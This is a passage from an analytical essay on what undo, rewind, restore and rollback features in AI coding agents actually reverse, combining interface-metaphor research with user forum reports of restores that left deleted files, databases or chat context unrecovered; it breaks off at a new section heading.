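According to Dix and colleagues, the difficulty lay in how Word grouped actions. Word 5.1 could undo only one step, but it counted a short run of uninterrupted typing as one step, as it did most uses of a dialogue box. Earlier versions had counted every typed character separately. A user who accidentally typed over a selected passage had usually pressed several keys before noticing, and undo could reverse only the last keystroke. Grouping the keystrokes solved this problem, but users could not see where one group ended and the next began.

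Without the numbers, this supports only the conclusion that some experienced users of an ordinary word processor wrongly predicted what undo would do in some situations. Their predictions were about how much of their own typing, all inside one document, would be reversed. The evidence doesn't show whether people expect a restore to reach beyond files, for example to a database. The problem of grouping does apply to agents, perhaps more strongly, because users know what they have typed but may not know which actions a single checkpoint covers when they have left an agent to work alone.

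Dix and colleagues also describe an inconsistency they found in Word 5.1. If a user deleted text by accident, undo still worked after switching to page layout view, but Word disabled it after switching to outline view. Nothing about the two views would lead a user to expect this. They use the case to argue that an undo that nearly always works can make people less careful. Word did grey out the command in the menu, so the user could see that it would not help. But a restore button that covers only some of an agent's changes usually looks just as available as one that covers them all.

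### Undo when several people change the same document

The models so far assume one user and one line of actions. Prakash and Knister wrote about editors in which several people work on a document at the same time. They write that users of such an editor usually expect undo to reverse their own last change, even if someone else has changed the document since. They offer this as an observation, not as the result of a study.

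Suppose Ann and Bob are editing a shared document. Ann makes a change, then Bob makes one, then Ann makes a second, and then Bob makes two more. Ann wants to undo her second change. An ordinary undo would have to remove Bob's last two changes as well. The editor could remove all three and then put Bob's back, but Bob might see his work briefly vanish for no apparent reason.

Prakash and Knister instead had the editor calculate how to reverse Ann's change starting from the current state of the document, where positions in the text may have shifted since she made it. If the text is "abcd" and Ann inserts an "x" at position 4, it becomes "abcxd". If Bob then inserts a "y" at the start, it becomes "yabcxd", and deleting the character at position 4 would remove the "c". The editor therefore has to move Ann's change past Bob's in the history, adjusting its position from 4 to 5, so that undoing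 it deletes the "x".

Prakash and Knister want this undo to leave the document as it would have been if Ann had never made the change and everyone else had still made theirs. Unlike going back in time, this can produce a document that never existed before, such as "yabcd" in this example.

The method can fail when a later change depends on an earlier one. Prakash and Knister give the example of a drawn circle with a radius of 6. One person doubles the radius to 12, and another sets it to 4. If the program undoes the doubling by halving the current radius, the radius becomes 2, a size the circle never had. If the program then undoes the second change by restoring the previous value, the radius becomes 12, although both changes have been undone and it should be 6. Their framework avoids such results by checking for conflicts and blocking the undo of any change that a later one depends on.

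Refusing to undo a change also caused problems. Prakash and Knister built the method into DistEdit, a toolkit for making shared text editors, and at first treated changes to neighbouring characters as conflicts. If Ann deleted a row of characters one at a time and Bob then typed something next to the last of them, Ann could not recover any of her text, because each deletion conflicted with the next. Users usually did not see why the undo had failed. When the developers loosened the rule, the editor sometimes produced wrong text. For example, a user who deleted the middle letters of "abcd" and restored them could get "acbd". The developers fixed this by storing a unique marker with each insertion and deletion to show exactly where between two characters it belonged.

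Some conflicts depend on what the text means. One author may revise a paper's abstract, and another may read the new abstract and change a later section to fit it. For such cases, Prakash and Knister adopt Abowd and Dix's principle that the system should not stop users from undoing a change if they could achieve the same result by ordinary editing. But undoing the revision can leave the later section at odds with the abstract. Dix writes in *Undo and History* that formal analysis of undo with several users confirmed that some "nasty cases" will always remain.

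### A user and an agent in the same files

A session with an agent is also a shared document, but the user generally wants to reverse the agent's changes rather than their own. Prakash and Knister's approach suits this because the editor records who made each change and can use that to choose which changes to undo. Suppose the agent adds the birthday box near the bottom of the customer page, and the owner corrects a spelling mistake near the top. The changes do not conflict, so this kind of undo could remove the box and keep the correction, which a restore that copies whole files back cannot do.

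If the owner had instead reworded the label on the birthday box, a program could not remove the box and keep the owner's wording in place. It would have to discard the owner's change, keep the agent's, or ask. DistEdit's developers faced a similar choice for cases where a user undid a group of changes and only some of them conflicted. They chose to undo as many as possible because they assumed users would prefer this to undoing none. This may be a worse choice for software than for prose, because a page with half of the agent's changes removed may not run at all.

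Changes can also depend on each other across files. Suppose the agent adds the birthday box, and the owner then writes a help page telling customers how to fill it in. A restore that removes the agent's edits and keeps the owner's will leave a help page about a box that no longer exists. A program that looks for conflicts only within files will miss this conflict, because the agent and the owner edited different files.

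The main obstacle to using this approach with agents is the shell. Prakash and Knister's framework assumes that people can change the document only through a fixed set of operations, each of which the program can reverse, so DistEdit saves each deleted character with the record of its deletion. Shell commands do not form such a set, and unless the product has already copied a file's old contents, it cannot construct the reverse operation.

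An agent may also work at the same time as the user or other agents. In *Undo and Redo Support for Replicated Registers*, which surveys current collaboration software and presents a new undo method, Stewen and Kleppmann (2024) note that simultaneous edits create a history that branches. "The previous state" is then ambiguous even for one file. If the agent and the user each made a change without seeing the other's, it could mean the state before the agent's change or the state before the user's.

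### Thimbleby's two conditions

According to Thimbleby (1991), undo is useful only if users know they have made a mistake and the mistake can be undone. He gives a Macintosh example in which undo works as its designers intended, but the user may not know that anything has gone wrong. When a user copies something, it replaces the contents of the clipboard, the hidden store for whatever was last cut or copied, and nothing in the document changes to show this.

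With an agent, the mistake is usually the agent's, so the user is even less likely to know about it. If the agent removes a database column that looks unused, the owner may find out only weeks later, when a monthly report fails. By then, the product may have deleted its old checkpoints. By contrast, the owner may learn of the email to forty customers within a minute and still be unable to take it back.

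A misleading label can make users think a mistake has been fixed when it hasn't. Suppose the owner notices that the agent has deleted the page templates, presses "rewind" and sees the conversation jump back to an earlier point. If the owner takes this to mean that the templates are back, they won't know that they still need to recover the folder from Git or a backup, which they could have done that afternoon.

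## What rewind, restore, rollback and time travel suggest

A shop owner who presses "rewind" and concludes that the deleted templates are back has assumed, from the word alone, that the agent's rewind works like rewinding elsewhere. Interface researchers call such a label a metaphor, and since the early 1980s they have argued about whether metaphors help users understand software or mislead them.

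### What people carry over from a familiar thing

An interface metaphor presents part of a program as something the user already knows. *Metaphor in UX Design* (Nielsen, 2025) describes its three parts as a familiar source, a new target, and a mapping between their features. For a computer folder, the source is a cardboard folder. Someone who knows that papers can be put in a cardboard folder and taken out again can guess how to store and retrieve a document.

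Gentner (1983) proposes in *Structure-Mapping* that when people apply knowledge from one domain to another, they mainly transfer the relations between things and leave behind the things' own properties. People expect a computer folder to contain documents, for example, but not to be made of cardboard. Similarly, users don't expect a checkpoint to be magnetic like a tape. They carry over from "rewind" the relation between earlier and later parts, in which the later part follows the earlier one and winding back returns them to the earlier one.

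Users look for such comparisons without prompting. Carroll and Thomas (1982), in *Metaphor and the Cognitive Representation of Computing Systems*, argued that the metaphors new users come up with themselves predict how easily they will master a system, and that an interface suggesting an unhelpful metaphor will be harder to learn. If they are right, giving a restore a neutral name would not stop users from comparing it to something.

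*Analogy considered harmful* (Halasz and Moran, 1982) questioned the usual advice of the time, which was to introduce computers by analogy, such as to a typewriter, a filing cabinet or an obedient servant. According to the summary in Barr's *User-Interface Metaphors in Theory and Practice* (2003), it recommended using analogy to explain single concepts, not whole areas of a system. "Rewind" works well for the single concept of going back to an earlier point in the conversation, but much less well as an account of everything an agent has changed.

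Erickson (1990), in *Working with Interface Metaphors*, describes a visitor who phoned him from the lobby of an office where he worked. She heard a recording of his voice saying that he was away and would get right back to her, and left a message. When he appeared half an hour later, she asked what had kept him. The voice mail system ran on a machine in another building and could take that long to notify him of a message. The recording had led callers to think of an answering machine on his desk, which would have had the message as soon as they hung up.

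Erickson proposed leaving the system alone but having someone else record the greeting and promise to forward the message. Callers would then think of an answering service and have some reason to suspect a delay. He did not test the new greeting.

### Where the source and the program differ

Gentner and Nielsen (1996), in *The Anti-Mac Interface*, list three classic problems with metaphors. (This is Don Gentner, not the Dedre Gentner of *Structure-Mapping*.) They compare a word processor with a typewriter, and each problem has a counterpart in checkpoints:

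- The program has a feature that the source lacks. Nothing about a typewriter would lead a user to look for a "replace" command. Nothing about a tape would lead a user to look for a way to rewind the conversation and leave the files as they are.
- The source has a feature that the program lacks. A typewriter can fill in any paper form that arrives in the post, and a computer of the 1990s usually could not. Rewinding a tape takes back everything recorded on it, and a restore often takes back only some of the agent's changes.
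- Both have the feature, but it works differently. Typewriters and word processors treat blank space in different ways. A tape keeps its later part until someone records over it, whereas Copilot CLI discards the later checkpoints as soon as the user rewinds.

When a name suggests something the program doesn't do, the misunderstanding does the most harm in a restore, because the user relies on something that has not happened. A user who overlooks a feature the program does have loses only a convenience.

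Gentner and Nielsen also describe a metaphor that hid the scope of a command. The Macintosh kept a separate store of discarded files for each disk, but its designers showed them all as one trash can to avoid confusing people. A user who emptied the trash to make room on a floppy disk therefore also deleted the discarded files on the hard disk. A program can match the object it imitates exactly, but Gentner and Nielsen say such programs tend to be weak. They mention an editor that behaved like a typewriter in every respect. A restore feature could not match time travel exactly, because no program can take back a sent email.

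Anderson, Smyth and colleagues (1994), in *Minimising Conceptual Baggage*, gave source features that the system lacks the name "conceptual baggage". Their method for choosing a metaphor, which the research project EMMANATE reproduces in its *Metaphor Test*, sorts the features of source and system into a grid with four boxes. Here is the grid for Copilot CLI's "rewind", with a tape as the source:

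| | Copilot CLI has it | Copilot CLI lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A tape has it** | The user returns to an earlier point and continues from there | Everything recorded goes back together; the later part remains and the user can wind forward to it |
| **A tape lacks it** | The user can restore the conversation without the files; the program skips files the user has edited since | Taking back an email |

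The baggage is in the top right box. Undoing a sent email is in the bottom right box, because neither rewinding a tape nor rewinding an agent undoes outside events. A user who expects "rewind" to undo the email must therefore be thinking of something other than a tape.

### Rewind and checkpoint

The comparisons in this part and the next three are based on an analysis of the words and icons, not on user tests.

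Read as a tape metaphor, "rewind" suggests that everything goes back together and that the user can go forward again. Rewinding a tape moves picture and sound back by the same amount and erases nothing, so the user can fast-forward to where they were. Claude Code's option to restore the code and keep the conversation is like winding back the picture but not the sound.

Rewinding a wedding video does not undo the wedding. The expectation that rewinding will undo events comes from a figurative use of the word, as when people wish they could rewind the last ten minutes. Both uses are common, and users cannot tell from the button which one its makers meant. Many younger users may know the word mainly from streaming services, where rewinding skips back a few seconds and leaves the film unchanged.

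"Checkpoint" is a familiar word from video games. When the player's character dies, the game returns the player to the last checkpoint, usually with the enemies, doors and supplies as they were. This return can be nearly complete because the game's whole world is data inside one program. The player normally cannot return to the abandoned attempt and has to play that part again. The word's use in games therefore suggests that going back to a checkpoint restores almost everything, and that users cannot then recover what they did after it.

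Agent checkpoints can differ from saved games on both points. The agent's world includes a database, a package registry and other people's inboxes, which the checkpointing program may not control. Replit and LangGraph also keep the history from after the checkpoint, which a player would not expect. A closer match is an online game in which one player goes back to the checkpoint while the others carry on and remember what happened.

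Distributed systems engineers know the word "checkpoint" from crash recovery, where they have long had to deal with messages the system has already sent, so they may expect less from a checkpoint than a gamer would.

### Restore and rollback

"Restore" needs an object, which can name what comes back, as in "Restore code". In "Restore checkpoint", the object is the saved record, so the user must already know what the record contains.

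Many Windows users know the word "restore" from System Restore, which returns system files, settings, drivers and installed programs to a saved restore point. It leaves personal documents alone, and the user can normally undo it. A typical agent restore instead changes the user's project files and leaves most installed programs as they are. Someone who learned the word from Windows could therefore wrongly assume that their own work is safe. In Kiro's editor, for example, a restore loses manual edits to the files Kiro has copied.

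Backups are another source of expectations. Restoring one brings back its contents and usually replaces later work, so a user who thinks of backups would expect to lose some work. People who use backups have often chosen which folders to copy, or can look up the list. An agent product selects a checkpoint's contents automatically, so a user who has never looked at its documentation doesn't know what the checkpoint includes.

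"Rollback" suggests the strongest guarantee, at least to programmers. A database transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or don't take effect at all. In a bank transfer, the program subtracts money from one account and adds it to another. If the second step fails, the database rolls back the first, and no money disappears. After a rollback, the only way to get the changes back is normally to repeat them.

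This guarantee depends on timing. Databases usually hide a transaction's changes from other users until the program commits them, so nobody else has acted on them if a rollback cancels them. After the commit, a rollback is no longer possible. An agent's changes generally take effect straight away, and the user decides afterwards whether to keep them. By then, a customer may have read the email, and another program may have used the altered file.

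Even in databases, the guarantee has exceptions. In MySQL and Oracle, for example, a command that removes a column commits immediately. If an agent removed the shop's unused-looking column in either one, the database's rollback could not restore it.

Programmers also say "rollback" when they replace a faulty release of a website with the previous one. This usually doesn't change the site's database, and it happens after users have seen the new version. This sense is closer than the database sense to what most agent checkpoints do. Someone who builds apps on Replit but has never been a programmer may know neither sense and understand "roll back" simply as going back.

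### Time travel

In fiction, a time traveller arrives in a world where everything is as it was, including other people's memories. Only the traveller remembers what came later. Depending on the story, the traveller may then return to the same future, change it, or start a separate one.

In data storage, services such as Snowflake and Google's BigQuery use "time travel" to mean reading a table as it stood at an earlier moment, up to a limited number of days ago. The query doesn't change the current table. People who work with data may therefore expect "time travel" to show them an earlier state without changing the present one.

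Replit uses "time travel" for exploring old versions of a project, which is fairly close to the database sense, but users can also restore a version. LangGraph's replay matches neither the fictional sense nor the database sense. In a story, travelling back to before the email was sent would undo it, so sending it again would leave each of the forty customers with one copy. A database query would not send an email. In a LangGraph replay from a point before the email, the customers keep the first copy and get a second.

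LangGraph's fork works like time-travel stories in which the traveller's changes start a new branch of history. But a fork creates a new branch only in the program's record. The world outside has a single history, which includes the effects of every branch.

Nielsen makes a related argument that "Back" and "Forward" are better names for web browser buttons than "Past" and "Future" would be, because they draw on people's experience of physical movement. He bases this on psychology, not on a comparison he ran. "Back" may have another advantage, because it describes where the user goes, and pressing it after paying in an online shop does not cancel the order. "Past" would sound more like a change in the state of the world. By the same reasoning, "rewind conversation" should create fewer false expectations than "time travel", though a test could show otherwise.

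### Circular arrow, clock and flag

An arrow that curves back to the left usually means undo in a word processor. A similar arrow curving the other way reloads a web page, and in a video player it may start the film again. Users may therefore expect such an arrow to remove the last change, fetch the newest version, or repeat what has already happened. Only the last of these fits a LangGraph replay, and users cannot tell from any of them how many layers will change.

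A clock, often with an arrow running anticlockwise around it, commonly marks a history. In a document editor, the user can bring back an old version of the whole document from the history. In a browser, clicking a history entry normally loads the page as it is now. The clock therefore suggests a list in order of time, whose entries the user may or may not be able to return to. It also suggests that the steps follow clock time, but Claude Code saves a checkpoint for each prompt, and an agent may work on one prompt for an hour.

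In many games, reaching a flag saves the player's progress, so a flag icon suits "checkpoint". In mail programs, a flag marks a message that needs attention, so a user could take a flag beside an agent's step as a warning. A user couldn't tell from either meaning what would be restored.

A word beside the icon may clarify which meaning applies. Nielsen argues that a word and a picture reinforce each other when they agree and make users hesitate when they conflict, as when an arrow for "share" looks like one for "upload". But "restore" beside a clock leaves the scope open, because neither the word nor the picture narrows it.

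Users may also read far more into an icon than its designer intended. Condon (1999), in *A Semiotic Approach to the Use of Metaphor in Human-Computer Interfaces*, interviewed two groups of users about a simple interface element. The interviews averaged under two minutes, but two independent researchers who sorted the answers found an average of 15 meanings per interview. The method prompts people to keep naming meanings, so it does not show how many they would think of while working.

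There is little evidence on whether pictures like these help understanding. Borgo, Abdul-Rahman and colleagues describe earlier findings on visual metaphors in data graphics as inconclusive in *An Empirical Study on Using Visual Metaphors in Visualization*. Their own experiment tested memory, visual search and understanding of concepts, not whether people can predict what a button will do.

### Promises and limits in the makers' own text

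Makers often describe these features in ways that encourage the broad reading of a name, but state the limits nearby. Kiro does this with its "everything", and Anthropic with its advice to delegate with confidence. Cline promises that a mistake would do almost no harm, without stating such limits. That may be true of a badly written function but not of a message sent to forty customers.

The promises in these texts are about results ("everything", "a mistake"), but the limits are about how the agent made a change, such as by a shell command. To tell whether a limit applies, a reader has to know which of the agent's actions went through the shell. The shop owner knows that the templates are missing but may not know how the agent deleted them, especially after handing over the job and doing something else. A reader can understand the whole page and still not know whether the folder will be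 restored.

The reassurance can also concern the way forward, as in the Cursor dialog that told users they could undo a restore later.

### What experiments have found

The experiment that fits checkpoints best is by Anderson and colleagues, and Condon describes it in detail. Participants played a member of a small software team and had to contact colleagues through a communication system. There were three versions of the interface with identical functions. Each used a different set of pictures to show whether a colleague was available, busy or unavailable:

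| Version | Available | Busy | Unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Open door | Door ajar | Closed door |
| Dogs | Dog standing | Dog burying a bone | Dog asleep in its basket |
| Colours | Green | Orange | Red |

Participants then answered questions about what the system could do, covering all four boxes of the grid. Those who had used the doors gave significantly more wrong answers about features that real doors have but the system lacked. They were as confident in these answers as in their other answers, and far fewer of them asked for a manual.

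The dogs also had many features that the system lacked, but these caused less trouble because people did not find them relevant to an office. The researchers suggested that when a comparison brings to mind many relevant features, people have trouble seeing where it stops applying. They thought the system's simplicity made this worse. If they are right, the same should happen with "rewind", which has many associations but labels a control that does rather little. Users would probably make plausible errors, such as expecting a deleted folder to return, rather than implausible ones, such as expecting a customer to forget an email.

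There is reason for caution, because the participants were computer science postgraduates and the system was far simpler than most commercial software. Condon therefore repeated the method with a more complex system and 33 people aged 17 to 60, all staff or associates of a research institute in Bremen. They used video calls, a shared drawing and email to discuss the design of a chocolate box. Eleven worked with an interface drawn as a room, eleven with one laid out as a newspaper, and eleven with one that used small figures, such as a postwoman who sent the mail.

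All of them completed the tasks. They then judged statements about the system as true or false. Guessing would give 50 per cent correct, and the scores were 47 per cent for the room, 47 per cent for the newspaper and 57 per cent for the figures. Condon found no sign that people did worse on features belonging only to the source, and concluded that users do not always form the kind of mental model the earlier researchers had assumed.

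This result is evidence against a general rule that metaphors distort users' beliefs. But the scores were so close to guessing that the questionnaire may have been unable to detect a difference between the kinds of question. The result also shows that people can use a system successfully while having little idea of what else it does. Someone who has restored a file several times without trouble could likewise know little about what else restoring does.

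Older work on text editors found a larger effect. Barr cites a study in which 62 of 105 errors by people learning a text editor came from mismatches between the metaphor and the program. He also reports that John Carroll and Robert Mack watched people learn a word processor and found that they kept interpreting it through what they knew about typewriters. Few people had used a word processor at the time, so the proportion of errors caused by the metaphor would probably be lower among programmers today.

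Other experiments have tested whether metaphors help, and found small benefits. Blackwell and Green report three experiments on visual programming, in which people build or read programs as diagrams. In one they added a pictorial metaphor to the language, and in the other two they explained the diagrams with an explicit metaphor. They compared novices with expert programmers, and the metaphors helped less than they had expected.

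Blackwell's *Metaphor in Diagrams* (1998) likewise found large differences between experts and novices, but metaphorical notation changed novices' performance only slightly. It mostly helped memory, and seemed to help most when people made up their own metaphor. The tasks involved understanding and remembering diagrams, so they provide little evidence about false expectations, but they do suggest that experience matters more than the metaphor.

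### The case for familiar words

The analysis of tapes and time machines may give the names too much importance, because a metaphor can become so familiar that people stop noticing it. Nielsen writes that online shoppers no longer think of a web page as being like a shopping cart and simply think of it as their cart. Barr points out that most users of word processors in 2003 had never used a typewriter. He assumes that users no longer expected a word processor to behave like a typewriter, though he notes that nobody had shown this. Someone who types /rewind every day may likewise think of it only as the command that opens a menu.

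This is a strong argument against tracing users' expectations to the tape, but a weaker one against tracing them to the everyday meaning of "rewind". Someone who has never seen a cassette still knows that rewinding means going back, and may expect everything to go back. The online shopping cart also works much like a physical one, so users seldom notice a difference that would remind them of the comparison.

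People are also good at ignoring absurd implications. Nobody thinks a computer desktop needs dusting, to use Nielsen's example, and few users can believe that a button will delete an email from a stranger's inbox. Most programmers know from Git that restoring files does not restore a database. But the wrong inferences people drew from the doors were reasonable. It is also reasonable to expect an agent's restore to bring back a deleted folder, and whether it does depends on the product.

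Experienced users learn from what the control does. Barr summarises the objections to metaphor of the software theorist Theodor Nelson, who argued that users do not want to stay tied to an introductory model once they know the system. If he is right, a misleading name matters mainly in the first few weeks. Barr also describes work by Carroll, Mack and Wendy Kellogg, who recommended encouraging users to explore so that they find where the metaphor does not match the system and learn to deal with it.

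Trying a restore is a good way to learn what it does, if the user tries it in a project they don't mind losing. In ordinary work, the first few restores may involve only edited files, which come back as expected, and the result differs from what the user expects only when the agent has used the shell. What users learn may also go out of date, since GitHub changed the scope of /rewind without changing its name.

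A familiar word is also easier to find. Someone who has just watched an agent ruin an hour's work will look for "undo" or "rewind", and might pass over "revert tracked edits". Blackwell's finding that metaphors mostly help memory supports this argument, although he studied diagrams, not command names. Failing to find the restore feature in time can do as much harm as misunderstanding what it covers.

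Finally, no short word could state the full scope of a restore. The shop's session alone involved seven layers, and the result for each can depend on the tool the agent used, the size of a file and whether the user has edited it since. A short label can still state part of the scope. "Restore code" gives the user no reason to expect the database or the email back, though a user might think it includes code that a shell command deleted.

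## What users say they expected from restore

Some users of AI coding agents have expected a restore to bring back files that the agent deleted or moved with a command, and complained publicly when it did not. The most detailed accounts are on Cursor's user forum, where the bug report form asks for the steps that led to the problem and the behaviour the user expected. Google's developer forum has similar reports about AI Studio, which builds apps from prompts in a web browser, and Antigravity, a code editor with its own agent.

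Staff replies sometimes settle whether a complaint reflects a misleading label or a defect, but many threads have no staff reply, and in those the cause remains a guess.

### Files that stayed missing

In *Deleted files are not restored when reverting a prompt*, a user of a June 2025 version of Cursor described asking the agent to gather some functions in one folder and remove the old files. Going back to the earlier prompt restored the modified files but not the deleted ones. The user had expected all the prompt's changes, including deletions, to be "fully reversible".

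Replies in other threads suggest that Cursor shared this expectation. In *"Undo all" does not bring back deleted files* (2025), a user asked the agent to delete a file, then clicked "Undo all", but the file stayed missing. Cursor's staff suspected that deleting a file also triggers the "Keep all" button, which makes the deletion permanent. They promised to improve this and said that checkpoints should still work. In *I just let him check error reasons*, someone told a user whose file the agent had deleted to click "Restore Checkpoint" on the message before the deletion. If checkpoints are meant to bring back deleted files, one that leaves them missing has a defect. The label "Undo all" is also a problem if, as staff suspected, "all" excludes deletions the product has already marked as kept.

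Users who tried the same steps did not always get the same result. TacoByte (2025) approved a deletion by mistake, found that restoring an earlier checkpoint did not recover the file, and asked whether this could possibly be intended. Another user, jake, repeated the steps on a Mac, and the restore button brought the file back, even though jake believed the agent had deleted it from the command line. The two users could have formed opposite beliefs about what the button does.

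The strongest statement of what checkpoints seem to offer is in *Lost 2000 lines of code because Cursor killed my file*, where one user wrote that "cursor makes you feel like you have automated Git" and can restore weeks of work. The user who started the thread had worked on a file for hours without committing it to Git, assuming that checkpoints worked, when Cursor reduced it to zero bytes. The user who made the comparison to Git also described the case of the moved app code, which appears in *Lost dozens of files* too, so the two threads should count as one case.

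Others in the thread disagreed. One replied, "Well, you should not feel that way." Another, jchase, saw checkpoints as a way to steer a chat that had gone wrong, and in the other thread compared relying on them to relying on Photoshop's history pane for a whole project. All of them had seen the same label, so the label alone cannot explain why only some treated checkpoints as a replacement for Git. The loss of the moved files may still have been a defect, but expecting weeks of recoverable history went beyond what Cursor promised, since its documentation describes automatic clean-up.

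A user can also keep the expectation after restore has failed to meet it. In *Agent wipes files; not recoverable through Agent Checkpoints*, Artemonim reported that Cursor's agent had emptied a file, that the change did not appear in the chat, and that "Restore Checkpoint" did not reverse it. Artemonim guessed that this was a rare random error, which implies they still believed checkpoints normally cover such changes.

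_Z11, an Antigravity user, wanted the undo feature to work or to report why it had failed. In *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, _Z11 reports that the agent ran a command that opened each file for writing before reading it, which erased the contents. About 54 files lost their code. "Undo changes up to this point" had no visible effect and gave no error message, so _Z11 restored the project from Git and lost the uncommitted work. Google could not reproduce the problem, and it is unclear from the thread whether the undo was meant to cover changes made by a command.

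Clear problems with a feature's label are easier to find when the maker confirms what the feature doesn't do. One example, which involved no AI agent, comes from Bubble, a visual app builder. In *"Revert to a previous version" does not restore data*, a user's workflow deleted data by mistake, so the user reverted the app. The workflow changed back, but the data stayed deleted. Asked whether this was intended, Bubble answered that it was "working as designed" and that its staff could restore the data by hand. The user had thought of the data as part of the app version, and Bubble had not.

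### Code that went back without the conversation

An AI Studio user wrote in *Restore Checkpoint in App Builder* that "you would expect 'restore checkpoint' to dial everything back". Restoring had returned the code to its earlier state, but the model still had the later conversation as its input and kept building on the instructions the user was trying to discard. The user restored several times before realising this.

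In *When reverting to a previous version*, the same user, P.N, added that the problem "isn't immediately obvious". P.N suggested a branch, or a separate control for resetting the chat, because a full reset would also delete the text of prompts that P.N still needed. The wording can lead a user to expect "everything" to be reset, even if the user, on reflection, wants something narrower.

Cursor's staff have agreed with users that the feature should do what its name suggests and return the model's context, as well as the files, to the earlier point. In *Reverting changes does not reset the context*, a user had followed the agent through a long and fruitless search for a bug, then returned to the prompt that started it. The files went back, but the model remembered the search and began it again. Staff first offered workarounds, but when the user objected, they accepted the point and called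 the behaviour "a design bug in the feature".

The word "restore" can lead people to think of the code and miss a question about the conversation. In *When restoring back to a checkpoint in chat*, a Cursor user asked whether the chat would remember the discarded part of the conversation. The first reply was that later changes would be undone, "otherwise its not a restore". The user had to explain that they were asking about the conversation, not the code.

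*Choose Your Own Adventure* (Exarhakos, Cheng and Guo, 2026) reports interviews with eight developers about programming with AI assistants. One wanted to keep the chat after returning to an earlier state and complained that current tools clear it. A restore that always cut the conversation back would meet the Cursor user's expectation but frustrate this developer.

An older Cursor report, *Restore accepts earlier changes*, concerns the record of which files a user has accepted, which few people would list as part of the project. The user wrote that an agent had changed 30 files, of which they had accepted 20 and left 10 for further work. After a failed attempt to fix those 10, the user restored the state before the attempt. Cursor marked all 30 as accepted, so the user no longer knew which ones still had problems.

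In *Restoration problem in Google AI studio*, a user tried moving a project's database from Supabase to Firebase, changed their mind and restored the version from the day before. When the user later sent new work to GitHub, it included some of the Firebase changes. The user had expected a restore to remove everything that came after the restored version. The user would see the same unwanted code from either of two possible causes. The model may have rewritten it from instructions still in the conversation, as in P.N's case, which would be a gap in the restore's scope, or AI Studio may have failed to discard it, which would be a defect.

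### Databases after a rollback

Replit's users complain more about databases. One user, who had to launch an app within 24 hours, wrote in *Rollbacks are freaking useless* that a rollback had restored some code, left the rest and broken the database. The user wanted rollbacks to cover "100% of the entire app", with an option to exclude the database. Replit now excludes the database by default. Either choice can break an app if its code and database end up from different points in time, because the old code may look for a table that the agent has since changed.

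Including the database did not solve everything for the user in *Rollback failed, how do I restore?*. The agent had broken the app while the user was setting up rules for who could read which rows of the database. After the rollback:

- The development database seemed to have returned completely.
- The published app's database kept its new tables, roles and rules, and only one table appeared to have gone back.
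- The stored database password and address that the user had edited did not return to their earlier values.
- The app's code still contained the bugs.

Replit does not include the published app's database in a rollback, so that part of the complaint is a problem with the feature's name. It is harder to explain why the table did go back and why the code was still damaged. For the code, either the rollback failed or the chosen checkpoint already contained the damage. The complaint's title, "Rollback failed," covers both a documented limit and a possible defect.

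### Work that disappeared with the restore

In *Editing a previous chat message in agent mode wipes work without warning*, a Cursor user edited an earlier message, intending to run the revised request on the current code. Cursor instead reverted all the code changes made since that message. Staff said this was intentional, a way to "rewind" the conversation, but conceded that there was no confirmation dialog. The user replied that Cursor could not expect people to "just know" and that the product had behaved differently a few days earlier. Nothing on the screen connected editing a message with restoring files, so the user's mistaken expectation did not come from a label.

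Where Cursor does show a dialog, its wording has confused at least one user. In *Preserve both versions when resubmitting*, Edmund described the dialog that appears when a user resubmits an earlier message, which offers "Continue and revert" and "Continue without reverting". Edmund chose what seemed to be the wrong option and overwrote an earlier chat. According to the reply, the first option returns the files to the checkpoint and the second leaves them as they are, but both delete the messages after the edited one.

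By that explanation, neither option would have saved the chat. The phrase "Without reverting" is accurate for files but wrong for the conversation, so Edmund was also mistaken in believing that the other button was the right one. This is the clearest evidence of a label problem in these reports, because the user blamed the wording and the reply confirmed that the control had worked as designed.

A precise label does not prevent every loss. */rewind deleted my code*, by yurukusa, gives a second-hand account of a complaint about Claude Code. The first option in the rewind menu, "Restore code and conversation", ran without showing which changes it would discard. Someone who pressed Escape twice by accident and then Enter could lose edits they wanted to keep, even though the label described exactly what the option did. yurukusa makes a free safety add-on for Claude Code, and so has an interest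 in the danger seeming serious.

Other reports of lost work describe plain defects. A user of Antigravity clicked the circular arrow beside an earlier message and got a dialog titled "Confirm Undo", which offered to delete files that the agent had modified since. According to *Bug Report*, the user expected it to restore the files' old contents and delete only files that had not existed at that point. Another user lost files this way twice in one day and recovered them from Git. Google later wrote that the problem should be resolved, so the user had understood the icon correctly. Cursor's staff similarly confirmed in *Critical Data Loss Bug* that they were tracking cases where undo deleted files instead of reverting changes.

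Four more reports concern Cursor versions built on 23 and 24 July 2025: *Deletes files when reverting* (2025), monsta's *Checkpoint failed and deleted multiple files*, *Interrupting a command and restoring checkpoint deletes project (see video)*, and *Restore checkpoint doing nothing*.

| Report | Version | What the user did | Result | Stated expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deletes files when reverting* | 1.3.0 | Clicked "Restore checkpoint" | The reverted files disappeared | Revert the changes without deleting files |
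| monsta | 1.3.0 | Restored after the agent had deleted files during an edit | Files still missing | Code as it was at the previous prompt |
| *Interrupting a command* | 1.3.2 | Cancelled a frozen chat while another was open, then went back to a checkpoint | Two files disappeared, and further restores did not recover them | None beyond an account of the loss |
| *Restore checkpoint doing nothing* | 1.3.2 | Restored a checkpoint | Nothing changed | All files and changes as they were before the prompt |

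So many failures within two versions suggest a faulty release. The last user wrote that the same control had worked a few hours earlier, before an update. These people expected the control to work as it normally did, and a different name would not have saved their files.

*Chat Checkpoints don't revert code properly* reports the opposite failure, in which the chat appeared to go back but the files kept the agent's changes. Staff attributed this to a known bug in how Cursor displays edits. Although this is purely a defect, a user who sees only the chat go back will reasonably conclude that the restore worked.

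### A restore that the user could not undo

*'Restore Checkpoint' permanently destroys change history* is the thread about the Cursor dialog that promised a reversible restore. The "Redo checkpoint" control had not appeared when the user needed it. A staff member who had just tested the feature replied that it worked, which makes a defect more likely than outdated dialog text. A later message in the thread reported that the feature also worked on small examples, and guessed that a second chat had interfered.

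If so, the dialog described the intended design correctly, and the user was right to believe it. The promise made the defect more harmful, since someone who thinks they can reverse a restore has less reason to save a copy first. After restoring scrambled their code's indentation, another user in the thread began keeping a second copy of the file after every edit.

AI Studio did not promise that users could go forward again after a restore, and P.N found that a restore did not create a new point in the chat to which the user could easily return. Reloading the page also removed the information about earlier restores, which left the user with the unwanted code.

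### Users who expected too little

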